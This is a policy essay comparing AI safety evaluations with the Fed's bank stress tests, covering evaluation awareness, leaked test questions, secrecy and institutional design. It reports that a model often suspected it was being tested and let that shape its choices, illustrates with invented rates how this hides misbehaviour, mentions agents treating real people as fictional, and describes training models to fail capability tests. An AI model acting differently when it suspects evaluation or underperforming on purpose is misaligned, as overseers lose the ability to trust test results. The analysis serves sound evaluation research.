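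AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The technical report behind this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

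A model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic measured something different for Mythos 5.2. The company looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, and found them in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, up from 32 percent for Opus 5, an earlier model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company hardly estimates how much this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The complaint is fair, because the size of the effect determines how far the test results can be trusted.

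Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of cases when it suspects nothing and in 1 percent when it suspects a test. (These rates, and the 5 percent below, are invented.)

| | In the test | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which the model suspects a test | 96% | 5% |
| Misbehaviour when it suspects (1%) | 0.96 points | 0.05 points |
| Misbehaviour when it doesn't (10%) | 0.40 points | 9.50 points |
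| Overall rate of misbehaviour | 1.4% | 9.6% |

The test would understate the problem by a factor of seven. The testers could limit their analysis to the runs in which the model suspected nothing, but a test with 43 runs would have only about two of these. They would need 2,500 runs to get 100. They would also have to identify those runs, and a model doesn't always state its suspicions.

An agent can also mistake the real world for a fictional scenario. AISI couldn't establish when its agents in July understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed the scenario was fictional. An agent that thinks the maintainer of a software project is fictional may do things to him that it would never do to someone it knew was real.

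The Fed's methods don't solve this problem. The closest parallel is the Fed's use of trading positions from a date the banks don't know in advance. AI testers could similarly make tests look more like ordinary work, or monitor models during ordinary work. Connecting a test to the real internet makes it more realistic, but such a connection also let AISI's agents reach real people.

### What should stay secret?

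A bank has to change its business to game the Fed's published equations, but a developer that obtains an AI test's questions can change a model's score by training the model on them, without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

Suppose a model refuses 60 percent of dangerous requests. If 30 of the 100 requests in a test leak and the developer trains the model to refuse them, its score rises to 72 percent (all 30 leaked requests plus 60 percent of the other 70). Tests of dangerous abilities have a similar weakness, but a developer that wanted to cheat on them would train the model to fail. Even an honest developer might train on leaked questions by accident, because much of its training data comes from the internet.

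So the case for secrecy is stronger for AI test questions than for the Fed's equations. It doesn't extend to everything else about a test, because critics can find faults in a method without seeing the questions. They could ask how many runs there were, whether the runs were independent, which filters were turned off and whether the model may have detected that it was being tested. AISI published enough about its July test for outsiders to raise most of these points.

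The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, is trying a version of this. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), the agency's new platform grades models in selected areas on data that NIST keeps private. Developers can't train on the questions, but the public can still learn how the platform works.

The White House has withheld far more than the test questions. Details of a hacking test might help attackers, so there is a good reason to classify them. It is much harder to see why the public can't know which models the framework covers, how long a review takes or what happens to a model that does badly. The Fed published its scenarios and each bank's results even in the years before 2019, when banks complained most about its secrecy.

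### Is the stress test a good template?

The case for copying the Fed rests mostly on its institutional arrangements. It tests every large bank whether or not the bank agrees, publishes the results by name, and has let auditors examine and publicly criticise its work. None of these practices requires a common unit of loss. An AI institute that published an unwelcome result about a popular model could earn trust, as the bank supervisors did in 2009.

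The argument against copying bank stress tests is that a government might adopt the number and the pass mark without the conditions that make them meaningful. Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio looked comfortable until the bank failed. An official safety score for AI models could mislead people in the same way, and probably to a greater degree, because nobody has checked such a score against decades of failures. Developers would also tailor their models to whatever the score measured.

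Barr's proposal to stop using test results to set capital is a good answer to part of this problem. AISI already works in roughly this way, so it can change its tests quickly, and developers have less to gain from gaming them. The drawback is that a bad result may lead to no action, or to action that comes too late, as with the examiners' findings at SVB.

On balance, the powers and the outside checks seem worth copying now, but not the formula. A legal duty on developers to give the institute access before release would improve British testing more than a better score would. The US government already has plenty of influence over releases, so its most useful step would be to publish the rules it applies.
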